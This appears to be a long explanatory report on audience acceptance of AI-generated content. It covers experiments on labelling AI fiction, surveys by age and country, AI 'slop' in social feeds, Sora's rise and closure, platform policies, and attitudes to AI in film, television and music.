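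The small sums limit the result less than one might expect. Nobody has to think hard about 18 cents, particularly when the money is a bonus, and a $15 novel also takes ten hours to read. But the small sums also made it easy to act on a principle. A participant who objected to AI fiction could have offered nothing and lost only the end of a short story, and the AI label evidently didn't lead many more people to do that. Six minutes of copying was also a substantial amount of work, at half the expected length of the whole study.

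The timing of the question seems a more serious problem. Participants had already read much of the story when they made their offers, and the researchers were paying them to take part, whereas someone who avoids AI fiction would never open the book. They also chose in private, so nobody could impress friends by refusing. Even the AI group had just read about the acclaimed author whose style the story imitated, which may have raised their opinion of it. The finding probably applies better to a reader who learns about the AI halfway through a serial than to one choosing between two books in a shop.

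### Separating the label from the text

Abel and Johnson used a single AI-written text, so they couldn't tell whether a person would have written a better one. Rae's experiment on perceived effort had the opposite limitation, because people had written all of its texts. Measuring the effects of the text and the label together takes two texts and two labels, which gives four combinations. In this invented example, readers score stories out of seven and half the labels are false:

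| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| AI text | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Each row shows how the same text is rated under different labels. With an AI label, the human text drops from 5.0 to 4.4 and the AI text from 5.2 to 4.6, so the disclosure penalty, meaning the fall in ratings, trust or demand when the same content has an AI label, is 0.6. Within each column, where the label is the same, the AI text rates 0.2 higher than the human text, which is its quality advantage.

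Suppose a publisher tests one human story and one AI story, both correctly labelled. It sees only the scores of 5.0 for the human story and 4.6 for the AI story, and concludes that the AI story is 0.4 worse. That figure is the quality advantage minus the disclosure penalty (0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4), and the test can't separate the two. The publisher would get the same result if the AI text were 0.4 worse and nobody minded the label, so it might try to improve prose that readers already prefer. If it ran the test without labels, and readers assumed that people had written both stories, it would see 5.2 for the AI story against 5.0 for the human one and expect no trouble.

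The penalty can differ between the two rows. If the AI text had scored 4.9 under the AI label, the penalty would be 0.6 for the human text and 0.3 for the AI text, and the average of 0.45 would match neither. A seller should use the row for the kind of text it sells.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University used this design in *Bot or not* (2026). They gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, with an authorship label that was sometimes false, according to *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones, and believing that a human wrote the story added another 3% (Il Foglio, *If the stories written by AI are more in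 line with readers’*, 2026).

If the two effects simply add up, an AI story honestly labelled as AI would still be about 3% ahead on quality, so the label shrank the AI stories' lead without reversing it. That lead is less certain than the label's effect because it depends on six particular stories, and three better human ones might have erased it. The label's effect depends less on the choice of stories, since the same stories appeared under both labels.

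Most things people read have no label, so even "labelled as human" isn't a neutral starting point. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar describes an experiment with Jiaqi Zhu that included an unlabelled condition. More than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. One group was told nothing about the source, and the others were told that it was a person, that it was an AI, or that it could be either. The penalty appeared only when people knew that AI had written the message. For a shop that has never labelled anything, the group told nothing is the right comparison, because that is how its customers read now.

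The penalty for AI-generated creative writing is fairly well established. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports on 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. The researchers tried several ways to soften the reaction, but it proved hard to reduce, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

### What blind tests and sales records leave out

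Blind comparisons go out of date quickly. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reported that a label-swapping study found ChatGPT's stories "nearly as good" as human ones. Two years later, Sears and Weisberg's readers put ChatGPT ahead. The studies used different stories and readers, but better models are probably part of the reason. Both studies found a penalty for the AI label, so a 2024 estimate of that penalty may still be useful when a quality comparison from the same year is not.

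Who judges the writing also matters. In research on AI imitations of authors, educated readers recruited online often rated the AI's writing higher from the start. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it* reports that experts moved sharply towards the AI's writing only after the researchers had trained the model on a particular author's books. A thriller publisher and a literary prize jury could therefore each run a sound blind test and get different results.

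Market records are valuable because people are spending their own money, but they rarely show what buyers believed. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to Amazon sales. Books in which more than a quarter of the text appeared to be AI-written made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of sales around their launch.

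That shortfall can't be a disclosure penalty, because none of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Weaker writing, cheaper covers or authors without a following could all explain it, so it doesn't prove reader resistance. The sales don't prove tolerance either, since many buyers presumably thought they were buying a person's work. The records do show that undisclosed AI books can sell in volume, which matters to competing novelists.

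Sales figures for AI-generated books also depend on the detector used to identify them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* warns that detection accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. Sales would be much better evidence of tolerance if a shop added a clear AI label to some titles on a known date and left similar ones unlabelled.

### How the answer changes with the population

Tolerance varies widely between groups, which an overall average doesn't show. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* reports a 2026 survey with Bentley University in which 49% of US adults took a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements. The share was 66% among people aged 18 to 29, 51% at 30 to 44, 38% at 45 to 59 and 46% at 60 and over. By party, it was 59% among Democrats, 49% among independents and 36% among Republicans.

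A seller can use such a breakdown to adjust the average to its own customers. Suppose 70% of a trainer brand's customers are aged 18 to 29 and the rest are 30 to 44. Going by Gallup's figures, about 62% of them would dislike AI-made advertisements (0.7 × 66 + 0.3 × 51). For a garden furniture firm with 80% of its customers aged 45 to 59 and the rest 30 to 44, the estimate is about 41%. Both estimates assume that a firm's customers think like other people their age, which may be wrong for a brand that sells mainly to illustrators.

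Gamers show a similar pattern. A survey by the research firm Quantic Foundry found that players' opinion of generative AI in games was very negative overall. Only 3% of those aged 13 to 17 viewed it positively, compared with 7% of those aged 18 to 24 and 22% of those aged 45 or older. Women and non-binary players were about 25 to 30% more likely than men to choose the most negative answer.

Young people do not necessarily dislike AI. Meltwater and YouGov's *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) surveyed 9,869 adults in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore, the UK and the US in February and March 2026. *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds* (Angelo) reports that 48% of people aged 25 to 34 were excited about a future with more generative AI, compared with 31% of those aged 55 or more. Men were more excited than women, at 45% and 34%. The survey covered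 different age groups and countries from Gallup's, but it also asked a different question, and someone can look forward to better AI tools while disliking AI-made advertisements.

Responses also differed by country. Excitement outweighed scepticism only in Germany (56% excited) and Singapore (55%). In the UK, 42% said they would trust a brand less if its content was AI-generated, compared with 34% in the US and 30% in Germany. The Agile Brand Guide's *Cultivating Trust in the Generative AI Era* reports that 82% of British and 78% of American respondents found AI use in news unacceptable, while Singapore stood out, with 35% accepting it.

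The type of content seems to matter more than the country. Across all seven countries, 53% accepted AI in entertainment, 47% in product advertising, 28% in influencer marketing, 21% in news and 18% in political advertising. Acceptance of AI in news was unusually high in Singapore, but still well below the average for entertainment.

### Why heavy users can be sharp critics

Young adults tend to use AI more than older people do, and they are also hostile to AI-made advertisements. The two are compatible because using a tool is different from being the audience for somebody else's use of it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that, among people who get news through AI, 48% of those aged 18 to 24 had used it to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of those aged 55 or more. A student who does this chooses the tool and gets the benefit, but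 when a clothing company generates a fashion model instead of hiring one, the company makes the choice and keeps the savings.

Frequent users may also recognize more of the AI-generated content they see. In *Bot or not*, people who reported more expertise with AI were better at telling the stories apart, while expertise in fiction didn't help. Frequent users also know from experience how little work a prompt can take, which matters if they judge a thing partly by the effort behind it.

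Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness about AI were nearly equal overall and that the same people often felt both.

This explanation is still partly a guess. Young adults use AI more and criticize it more, but that doesn't prove that the same people do both. Abel and Johnson found that the label's effect on payment didn't differ significantly between people who followed AI news closely and those who didn't. Sears and Weisberg found that people with more positive views of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI-generated, so attitude may be a better predictor than use. A survey question about one can't replace a question about the other.

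### Common errors

Self-selected samples are easy to collect, but they are hard to interpret because people with strong opinions are more likely to volunteer. Quantic Foundry's 1,799 respondents, for example, had come to its site for a quiz about what motivates them as gamers and then volunteered for more questions. Recruiting more people the same way wouldn't remove this bias.

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a blind test on his blog, with stories by four professional authors and four by ChatGPT. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, 964 readers took part, and ChatGPT wrote three of the four top-rated stories. But Lawrence (2025) cautioned that the people he could attract like to read books, and that short stories are less popular. His results may be a poor guide to how the same readers would judge a novel.

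Small samples also make results imprecise. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, had 20 people compare two ChatGPT stories with one by Alberto Moravia, and the AI stories did slightly better. But if 20 people are chosen at random from a population split 50–50, their answers could easily split anywhere from about 30–70 to 70–30. The Meltwater and YouGov survey had at least 1,050 US respondents, according to Radio Ink's *Consumer Confidence in AI Sinks Fastest Around News*, so its margin of error is about three points either way.

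Meltwater, which paid for that survey, sells media monitoring and consumer research to brands. Its press release (Meltwater, 2026) reported that 32% would trust a brand less for using AI-generated content and 15% would trust it more, under a heading about closing the trust gap "through intention". YouGov's sampling gives no obvious reason to doubt the numbers, but they don't show that good intentions would close the gap. Readers of a vendor's survey can usually skip the advice and use only the questions and percentages.

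Many survey questions don't specify how much of the work AI did. "AI in entertainment" could be a film in which a model cleaned up the sound or one that a model generated from start to finish, and respondents have to guess which. The amount matters, since 75% of Gallup's respondents accepted disclosed AI use for brainstorming and early drafts but only 53% for the final advertisement. It's harder to predict how people will treat a mixture. In the experiments that PsyPost describes, people judged work by a human and an AI together as harshly as work by an AI alone. But when Asano and Bastos, in *How Creative is AI writing?*, had 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing rank story endings, the collaborative ones came top. A better question would describe how the work was made, for example "a carpenter filmed this and an AI voice reads her script".

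People are much worse at spotting AI-generated content than they think. In the Meltwater and YouGov survey, 58% of respondents believed they could spot it, rising to 80% among those aged 18 to 24. Sears and Weisberg gave 905 people a human story and a ChatGPT story and asked which was the human one. About 40% answered correctly in one experiment and 52% in the other, while guessing would give 50%. Participants in *A moral Turing test* (2026) did somewhat better with written justifications for moral and other choices. They consistently beat chance, but their accuracy stayed below 75%.

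Even in careful surveys of representative samples, people remember only the AI-made advertisements they recognized as AI-made, which are probably the clumsiest. A question about "the AI ads you have seen" therefore measures opinion of bad ones, plus some human-made ones that looked artificial. Researchers can reduce the problem by showing everyone the same advertisement, asking whether they like it, then asking who or what they think made it, and only then telling them.

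## Memes, short videos and social feeds

Someone scrolling through a social feed might see an AI-generated video of a cat in an apron burning pancakes. They didn't pay for the clip or look for it, they don't know who made it, and they will be watching something else in fifteen seconds. A visible error, such as a hand with six fingers, may even make it funnier. Like the meme of a pigeon conducting a job interview, the clip does well on all three questions to ask about a new use of AI.

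Li and Banks compare AI-generated clips to early picture memes, which critics disparaged in public but people enjoyed in private. People never expected much of this kind of content, whoever made it. Those low expectations explain why people accept a single clip, but not why feeds full of them make some people so angry.

### What people call slop

"Slop" has meant various kinds of waste since about 1400. In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films and other culture they thought lazy and interchangeable, and after image generators appeared, people began using it for AI pictures. In June 2025, the Cambridge Dictionary added a sense for online content of very low quality, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", which also covers content made by people without AI.

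To learn how ordinary users understand the term, Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, written between January 2023 and 7 October 2025, and grouped them by topic. A post could belong to several groups, so the counts add up to more than 516.

| Theme | Posts and comments | What they were about |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Bad visuals (108), immoral scenes (92), incoherent stories (63), falsehoods (39), non-human origin (35) |
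| Algorithmic overreach, meaning platforms that push unwanted clips | 110 | Repetition and clutter (43), a worsening platform (41), loss of control (30), suspicious likes and comments (19) |
| Resistance | 103 | Blaming those responsible (60), warning of harm to society (25), trying to avoid or stop it (24) |
| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment (68), nostalgia for an older internet (12) |

Non-human origin was the least common of the five defects. Posters complained far more about what they saw on screen, such as a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit", or characters who became rich between shots. Li and Banks expect that some of these complaints may fade as the models improve. Complaints about immoral scenes, such as the abuse of a kitten, will probably persist, because better models would only make those scenes more convincing.

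The 68 posts about enjoyment make up about 13% of the sample. Some posters used the insult "slop" approvingly. One wrote "This is the AI slop that I want" about a cute cat, and another praised a clip of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as high-quality slop. Others thought a clip they liked couldn't be slop by definition. A company that counts every mention of "slop" as a complaint will therefore overestimate how many people object.

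The 13% is a poor guide to viewers in general, because Li and Banks chose the posts by searching for the term "AI slop". Someone who laughs at the cat and scrolls on has no reason to visit a forum about slop, and the search would also miss someone who complains of "AI spam". The share of all viewers who enjoy these clips could be much higher. If anything, 13% is surprisingly high for people posting in these forums.

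### What people object to

Some viewers object to the clip itself, for example because it has a distorted face or a stupid plot. They would be satisfied with a better clip, or with no more clips from that channel.

Other objections are to the quantity of AI-generated clips. Posters described repeatedly seeing the same cat in slightly altered plots. A person can enjoy each of these clips and still hate a feed full of them. In a March 2026 survey of 307 US consumers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 49% agreed that generative AI had made the quality of available content worse, rising to 57% among younger consumers. With so few respondents, the first figure could be off by about six points and the second by more, so the age gap is uncertain. The question was also about content in general, so someone who enjoys the cat clips could still agree. *Consumers say GenAI has made content quality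 worse* (Davison, 2026) quotes Gartner analyst Kate Muhl as saying that AI is increasing the volume of media that people encounter "but not necessarily the value".

This is a problem for any platform that judges clips one at a time. If AI cat clips hold viewers slightly longer than clips by human comedians, a recommendation system that always picks the clip with the longer viewing time will keep choosing the cat clips. No single choice will look like a mistake, and the harm will appear only when viewers get bored with the feed as a whole and open another app. To detect it, the platform could show a random group of users fewer AI clips for a couple of months and check whether they come back more often than everyone else.

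Some viewers want no AI clips at all but can't get rid of them. Forum posters in Li and Banks reported erasing a decade of viewing history and pressing "not interested" hundreds of times, only to see more slop. Such buttons adjust what a platform recommends, but they don't exclude a whole category. According to one of its vice presidents, Facebook treats slop the same as content made by people and uses users' reactions to decide who sees it. An angry comment is also a reaction, and Li and Banks ask whether complaining about slop helps to spread it. If it does, a busy comment section is poor evidence that people like a clip. Posters also suspected that bots were inflating engagement numbers, but their suspicion doesn't establish how common that is.

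The last objection is to being fooled. It concerns realistic footage more than cartoon cats, so it grows as models improve. In an October 2025 survey of 1,539 US consumers, Gartner (2026) found that 68% frequently wondered whether what they saw was real. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports interviews with four social media viewers, one of whom enjoyed playful videos that were clearly synthetic. The same viewer had struggled to correct a parent who shared fabricated footage, and had increasingly come to presume that content was synthetic, a suspicion that also hurts people who post real footage.

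### From Ghibli pictures to the end of Sora

In the spring of 2025, people used ChatGPT to redraw their family photographs in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Around the same time, "Italian brainrot" spread on TikTok, with AI-generated creatures such as a shark in trainers and a ballerina with a coffee cup for a head. Neither craze depended on fooling anyone, but the Ghibli pictures offended people who thought OpenAI was exploiting the studio's style.

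Two companies then built feeds of only AI-generated video. Meta launched Vibes in its Meta AI app and on the web on 25 September 2025, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Meta unveils new AI video feed Vibes* (2025). Users could make a clip from scratch or remix someone else's. OpenAI released its Sora app the same month. It let people insert themselves into short videos and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

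The excitement over Sora was brief. Monthly downloads peaked at 3.2 million in November and fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, according to Appfigures, an analytics firm cited in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. Downloads count only new arrivals, so they could fall because everyone interested already had the app, but the number of users fell too. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora grew to about a million users and then dropped to around 500,000. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* draws on the same report, whose figures are for daily users. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) gives 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. If that figure and the 500,000 daily users are both about right, only about one in nine of the month's users opened the app on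 a given day, so most didn't use it daily.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API, the service that let other companies' software use the model. Disney had planned to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company, but the deal collapsed before either side paid anything.

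Sora closed for reasons beyond viewers' response to it. OpenAI was short of computing power and wanted it for products with better prospects, as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. The Decoder also mentions copyright trouble and a worry inside the company that low-quality clips would damage its brand. Estimates of the running cost range from about $1 million a day in The Decoder to $15 million in PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), which puts Sora's total earnings at $1.4 million. Even on the lower estimate, those earnings would have covered less than two days. An app with half a million daily users might have survived if it had been cheaper to run.

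People also continued to like AI video elsewhere. Kling AI, a Chinese video generator, had 7.8 million monthly users in March and was still growing. According to PetaPixel, Sora clips of cats ringing doorbells and arguing in restaurants had spread widely on other social networks. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* reports that people who loved the app were drawn mainly to making videos, although they browsed the feed too. These observations suggest that people like making AI clips and seeing some of them among other posts, but that fewer want to keep returning to a feed that shows nothing else.

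Meta's Vibes feed may be a counterexample. Meta extended it to Europe in November 2025, and it was still running in August 2026. Social Media Today reported that Meta cited "strong early traction" when it began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico. CNBC's *Meta’s AI app has seen growth soar since launch of Vibes* (2025) reports a 56% rise to 3.9 million downloads, but that figure covers the whole Meta AI app. People also install the app to use its chatbot or set up Meta's glasses, so the downloads don't show how many people watch Vibes.

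People who chose an all-AI feed still cared about authenticity, in both senses. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Commenters checked whether shadows and splashes were physically plausible. Some forgot they were watching AI, and several predicted that their mothers or "Facebook moms" would think a clip was real. Some suspected that other commenters were bots.

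Sora users were also possessive about prompts. The app encouraged them to remix one another's videos, but some regarded this as theft. "Wow thanks for stealing my content," wrote one, and others demanded credit or advised creators to keep their prompts secret. Creators may therefore care a good deal about being credited, even when viewers don't care who made a clip. A platform that adds a remix button should probably credit the earlier version automatically. However, the study used only videos with at least ten comments, and people who comment may feel more strongly about ownership than those who only watch.

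### Where tolerance ends

Sora users made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI cracked down only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union. View counts could not have revealed this problem, because the people most hurt were relatives, not viewers. Shen and colleagues found that some commenters discouraged others from misusing real people's images, while users elsewhere on the app swapped tips for getting round the prompt filters. Since February 2025, YouTube has banned realistic simulations of dead people describing their deaths or violence they experienced.

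Acceptance of AI-generated disaster videos seems to depend largely on whether anyone could believe them. The Reddit user whose favourite slop was absurd disasters was responding to a video of people falling from a cliffside thrill ride. Another poster complained of "scary footage" of people destroying occupied bridges. Hardly anyone would check the news for the ride accident, but a convincing video of a bridge collapse could send people looking for relatives. LeeYouk's viewers had similar worries about fabricated news and politics, and also worried that people respond less to real events when they suspect a fake.

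A clip can be cruel even when it is obviously unreal. Posters condemned videos of kittens in a blender and distressed puppies on train tracks, as well as scenes that suggested rape. Cute animals didn't excuse these clips, and some posters thought the animals were there to disguise a fetish. Li and Banks suggest that some defects may make a clip unacceptable whatever its other merits, while a good story can make up for others. Cruelty seems to be one of the unacceptable defects, at least for these posters. Li and Banks propose an experiment that varies the defects to find out which ones a good story can make up for.

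### What the platforms have changed

YouTube has relied largely on withholding money. In July 2025, it renamed its rule against paying for "repetitious content" as a rule against "inauthentic content", and made clear that the rule covered mass-produced videos, which it said it had never paid for. The rule applies to videos that look as if they came from a template, whether a person or AI made them, and a violation can cost a whole channel its income. A channel of AI-generated clips can still earn money if each clip is clearly different. By July 2026, Tubefilter reported, YouTube had changed the name again, to one beginning with "Generic or Repetitive", which describes the rule more accurately.

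YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting AI slop a priority for 2026 while promising to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). By late January, 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels had disappeared or lost all their videos, according to a count by the video company Kapwing reported in GizChina's *YouTube Removes Major “AI Slop” Channels After Study Reveals Billions of Views* (2026). Together, the 16 had about 35 million subscribers, according to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?*. The other 84 remained, and Tubefilter (2026) found several slop channels in its latest global top 50.

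Pinterest came closer to an off switch in 2025, when it let users reduce the amount of AI-generated content they see in particular categories, according to EMARKETER's *Pinterest ups genAI controls to address user, advertiser concerns*. The setting doesn't remove AI images entirely. Pinterest recognizes them partly by markers in the image file, and Social Media Today notes that anyone can remove these by taking a screenshot.

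TikTok has expanded its automatic labels for AI-generated content, but labels can affect trust only if they appear. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads carrying standard signs of AI origin received a label. Only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in the sample had one.

Platforms generally require labels only for AI-generated content realistic enough to mislead, so the maker of a cartoon cat doesn't have to label it. That is sensible if the aim is to stop people being fooled, but a filter that relied on those labels would do little to help a viewer who is tired of cartoon cats.

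There is little evidence that any of this has worked. YouTube removed some very large channels, but new ones can take over their viewers. It would be more useful than counting removed channels to measure the share of viewing time that goes to mass-produced AI clips before and after each change, and how often such clips still reach people who have asked not to see them.

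## Music, film, television and books

People are less accepting of AI in films, albums and books than in their feeds. This isn't surprising, because a film takes two hours and the price of a ticket, and people often choose it for who is in it, whereas a clip in a feed may last fifteen seconds and feature no one the viewer follows. Acceptance also depends on which part of a work uses AI. Most people accept subtitles translated by AI, but most object to an AI-generated character in a role that an actor would normally play.

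### From subtitles to leading roles

Audiences are most uncomfortable when AI generates a whole work or replaces a human performance, according to Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026), a July report from a company that sells entertainment data. The table uses three US surveys to show how much less accepting people are of these uses in film and television. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) reports what 1,106 adults consider acceptable for filmmakers to do. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) gives net comfort, the share of people who are comfortable minus the share who are uncomfortable. In a May 2024 poll for Variety VIP+, the polling firm HarrisX asked 1,001 adults how comfortable they were, and TheBlaze's *Far more consumers are turned off by AI-generated content* lists the results.

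| Use of AI | Acceptable / unacceptable, YouGov | Comfortable, HarrisX | Net comfort, Luminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% / 17% | – | – |
| Sound effects | – | 55% | +11 |
| Visual effects | 61% / 21% | 51% | +10 |
| Animation | – | 52% | +7 |
| Dubbing | 52% / 27% | 42% | +2 |
| Music | 37% / 44% | About 42% | – |
| Writing the script | 25% / 57% | – | – |
| AI character in a human role | 18% / 65% | 30% | Among the lowest |
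| Re-creating a dead actor | 18% / 59% | 27% | Among the lowest |
| Replacing all actors | 11% / 75% | – | – |

The uses rank in much the same order in all three surveys, but the levels differ. For visual effects, YouGov's first figure minus its second is +40, four times Luminate's result. One reason is that Luminate let people answer "indifferent", and about a third did. People may also find it easier to call something acceptable than to feel comfortable with it. A studio can therefore rely on these surveys to rank uses, but not to predict how many viewers will object to a particular use.

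British viewers rank the uses similarly. Deloitte found that 59% were comfortable with AI for translation and subtitles, while 62% thought it shouldn't help write scripts and 81% thought it shouldn't replace prominent actors.

Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026) describes research by Hub Entertainment Research in late 2025, in which viewers were keenest on AI that recommends something to watch or talks them through the choice, neither of which changes the film itself. AI-generated actors made even people who were otherwise relaxed about AI uneasy. The enthusiasm for recommendations is a little odd, because people in the earlier experiments resisted a machine's advice on matters of taste. Perhaps viewers accept it because they can always turn off a bad film and have got used to recommendations from years of streaming.

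People do not always object more when AI does more of the work. 57% of YouGov's respondents objected to AI writing a film's script, but only 42% objected to AI generating all the visuals and sound from a script by a human, although the second film would contain far more AI-generated material.

The amount of AI explains another pair of answers even less well. Replacing all the actors with AI characters was unacceptable to 75%, but an entirely AI-generated film "without human actors or writers" was unacceptable to only 63%, even though it removes the writers as well as the actors. The word "replacing" probably accounts for the gap, because it makes people think of someone losing a job. Hub's respondents also cared about who benefits. About 40% were completely comfortable with ordinary people using AI for personal reasons, roughly twice as many as for commercial use by companies or influencers.

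Something similar seems to apply to digital replicas, which are AI-made likenesses of a real person's face, body or voice. In the HarrisX survey, 47% accepted dubbing that used the original actor's voice in another language, slightly more than accepted ordinary AI dubbing. Only about 27% accepted a replica acting in place of the real person, living or dead. Respondents evidently distinguished between translating an actor's own performance and creating one the actor never gave.

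Surveys have found different patterns by age. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) found that people aged 55 and over were the least interested in AI-assisted content. In YouGov's poll, people aged 65 and over were the most accepting of AI visual effects, at 74%, compared with 49% of those under 30. Both findings could be true if older people think filmmakers should be free to use AI but don't plan to watch the result.

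Luminate also found that teenagers aged 13 to 17 were more interested than not in AI-assisted work of every kind, while those aged 18 to 24 were much more negative, with a gap of 58 points for AI-scripted films and shows. It seems unlikely that opinions change this much around age 18. Luminate's own earlier figures showed interest in AI-written films falling sharply among the youngest viewers between May and November 2025, and the youngest gamers in Quantic Foundry's survey were the most hostile. Filmmakers with a teenage audience would do better to survey that audience directly than to rely on these figures.

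TheWrap's *Consumers’ Time Spent With AI Platforms, Content to Increase 29% by 2029* reports that 51% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal were neutral or excited about seeing a film whose script, acting and music were all AI-generated. Only 13% were excited. About half were neither excited nor neutral, which is close to the 53% in YouGov's poll who said an AI-generated character would make them less interested in a live-action film. The Alvarez & Marsal result looks more favorable to AI films mainly because its headline figure counts the neutral and excited half rather than the rest.

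### Netflix's effects and Tilly Norwood

About 300 Netflix productions have used AI, a senior director at the company told an audience at the Busan film festival in October 2026. The uses included planning shots, designing sets, editing and visual effects, according to The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec*. These uses are at the accepted end of the table, and subscribers have kept watching. But the executive didn't name the productions, so most viewers can't have known which ones used AI, and their viewing doesn't show that they tolerate it. Polls are still the better evidence that people accept these uses.

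CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* reported that Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" from the company Particle 6, got its first leading role in a feature film in July 2026. The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* quotes the actors' union as saying that audiences "aren’t interested in watching computer-generated content untethered from the human experience". The union isn't neutral, because its members compete with Norwood for work, but the polls mostly support its claim. In YouGov's poll, only 6% said that an AI character would make them more interested in a film.

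Norwood's creator presented it again at the Zurich Film Festival in September, according to The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland*. Publicity like this will make the film's ticket sales hard to interpret, since some people will go out of curiosity. Poor sales would also be hard to interpret. *Run to the West*, promoted as South Korea's first fully AI-assisted feature, did very badly at the box office, but critics also thought it looked terrible, so viewers may have stayed away because of the AI or because of the reviews.

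AI-made short dramas could show more clearly whether audiences accept AI-generated entertainment. People watch them on their phones in episodes of a minute or two and often pay to unlock the next one, so they repeatedly decide whether to continue. If a large audience knew a drama was AI-made and kept paying for it, that would be strong evidence against the surveys.

Some films use AI in ways that fall between Netflix's effects and Norwood. *Emilia Pérez* used it to extend the vocal range of one of its lead actresses and won two Oscars, although, according to Duke University, people argued online about whether such tools undermine a performance. Oscar voters work in the industry, so their votes are weak evidence of what the public accepts.

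Even uses of AI that do well in surveys can provoke a backlash. In August 2026, Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, was watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* when it switched to an animated segment that looked wrong to him. He guessed it was AI-generated and found it "really off-putting", Cheng (2026) reports in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*. Roth admitted that some scenes used generative AI, and people attacked him for it on social media. An earlier horror film, *Late Night With the Devil*, faced a boycott over three AI-generated still images, according to Variety VIP+.

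These reactions are consistent with animation's positive net comfort in Luminate's figures, because a positive average can include many unhappy people. Advanced Television's *30% of consumers uncomfortable with GenAI in animation* (2025) reports that 30% of film and television consumers dislike AI illustration. If a million people see a film, that is 300,000 people, and a few thousand of them are enough to cause an uproar. Horror fans who go to see a particular director's work may also care more than the average survey respondent about who made it.

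### Why uploads don't measure demand for AI music

In music, people also distinguish between AI that helps an artist and AI that replaces one. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which Ipsos conducted for the streaming service Deezer. In it, 45% thought it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54% thought it unacceptable for the artist to make a whole track with AI and little human involvement. In a Luminate study, 46% of US listeners were uncomfortable with a new song performed by an AI voice, a higher share than for any other use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*.

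Opinion of AI music seems to be getting worse. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that net interest in it in the US fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. About a third of people were indifferent.

The supply of AI music has grown rapidly. Deezer, which runs a detection tool on every track it receives, was getting 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, or 34% of uploads (Deezer, 2025). By October 2026, this had risen to nearly 90,000 a day and more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Yet these tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of all streams on the service, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

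The fraud is possible because many streaming services divide royalties according to each artist's share of streams. Someone can upload thousands of generated tracks, have bots play them, and collect money that would have gone to other musicians. Deezer withholds royalties for the fraudulent streams it detects. If 85% of the streams of generated tracks are fraudulent, real people account for 15% of that 1–3%, or roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all listening on Deezer. The true share is probably higher, because 85% is Deezer's upper estimate.

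The number of uploads shows how cheap it is to make a track and how tempting it is to try to profit from one, but not that anybody wants to listen. In July 2026, Deezer started removing AI tracks that nobody had played for six months, according to the Hungarian site PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

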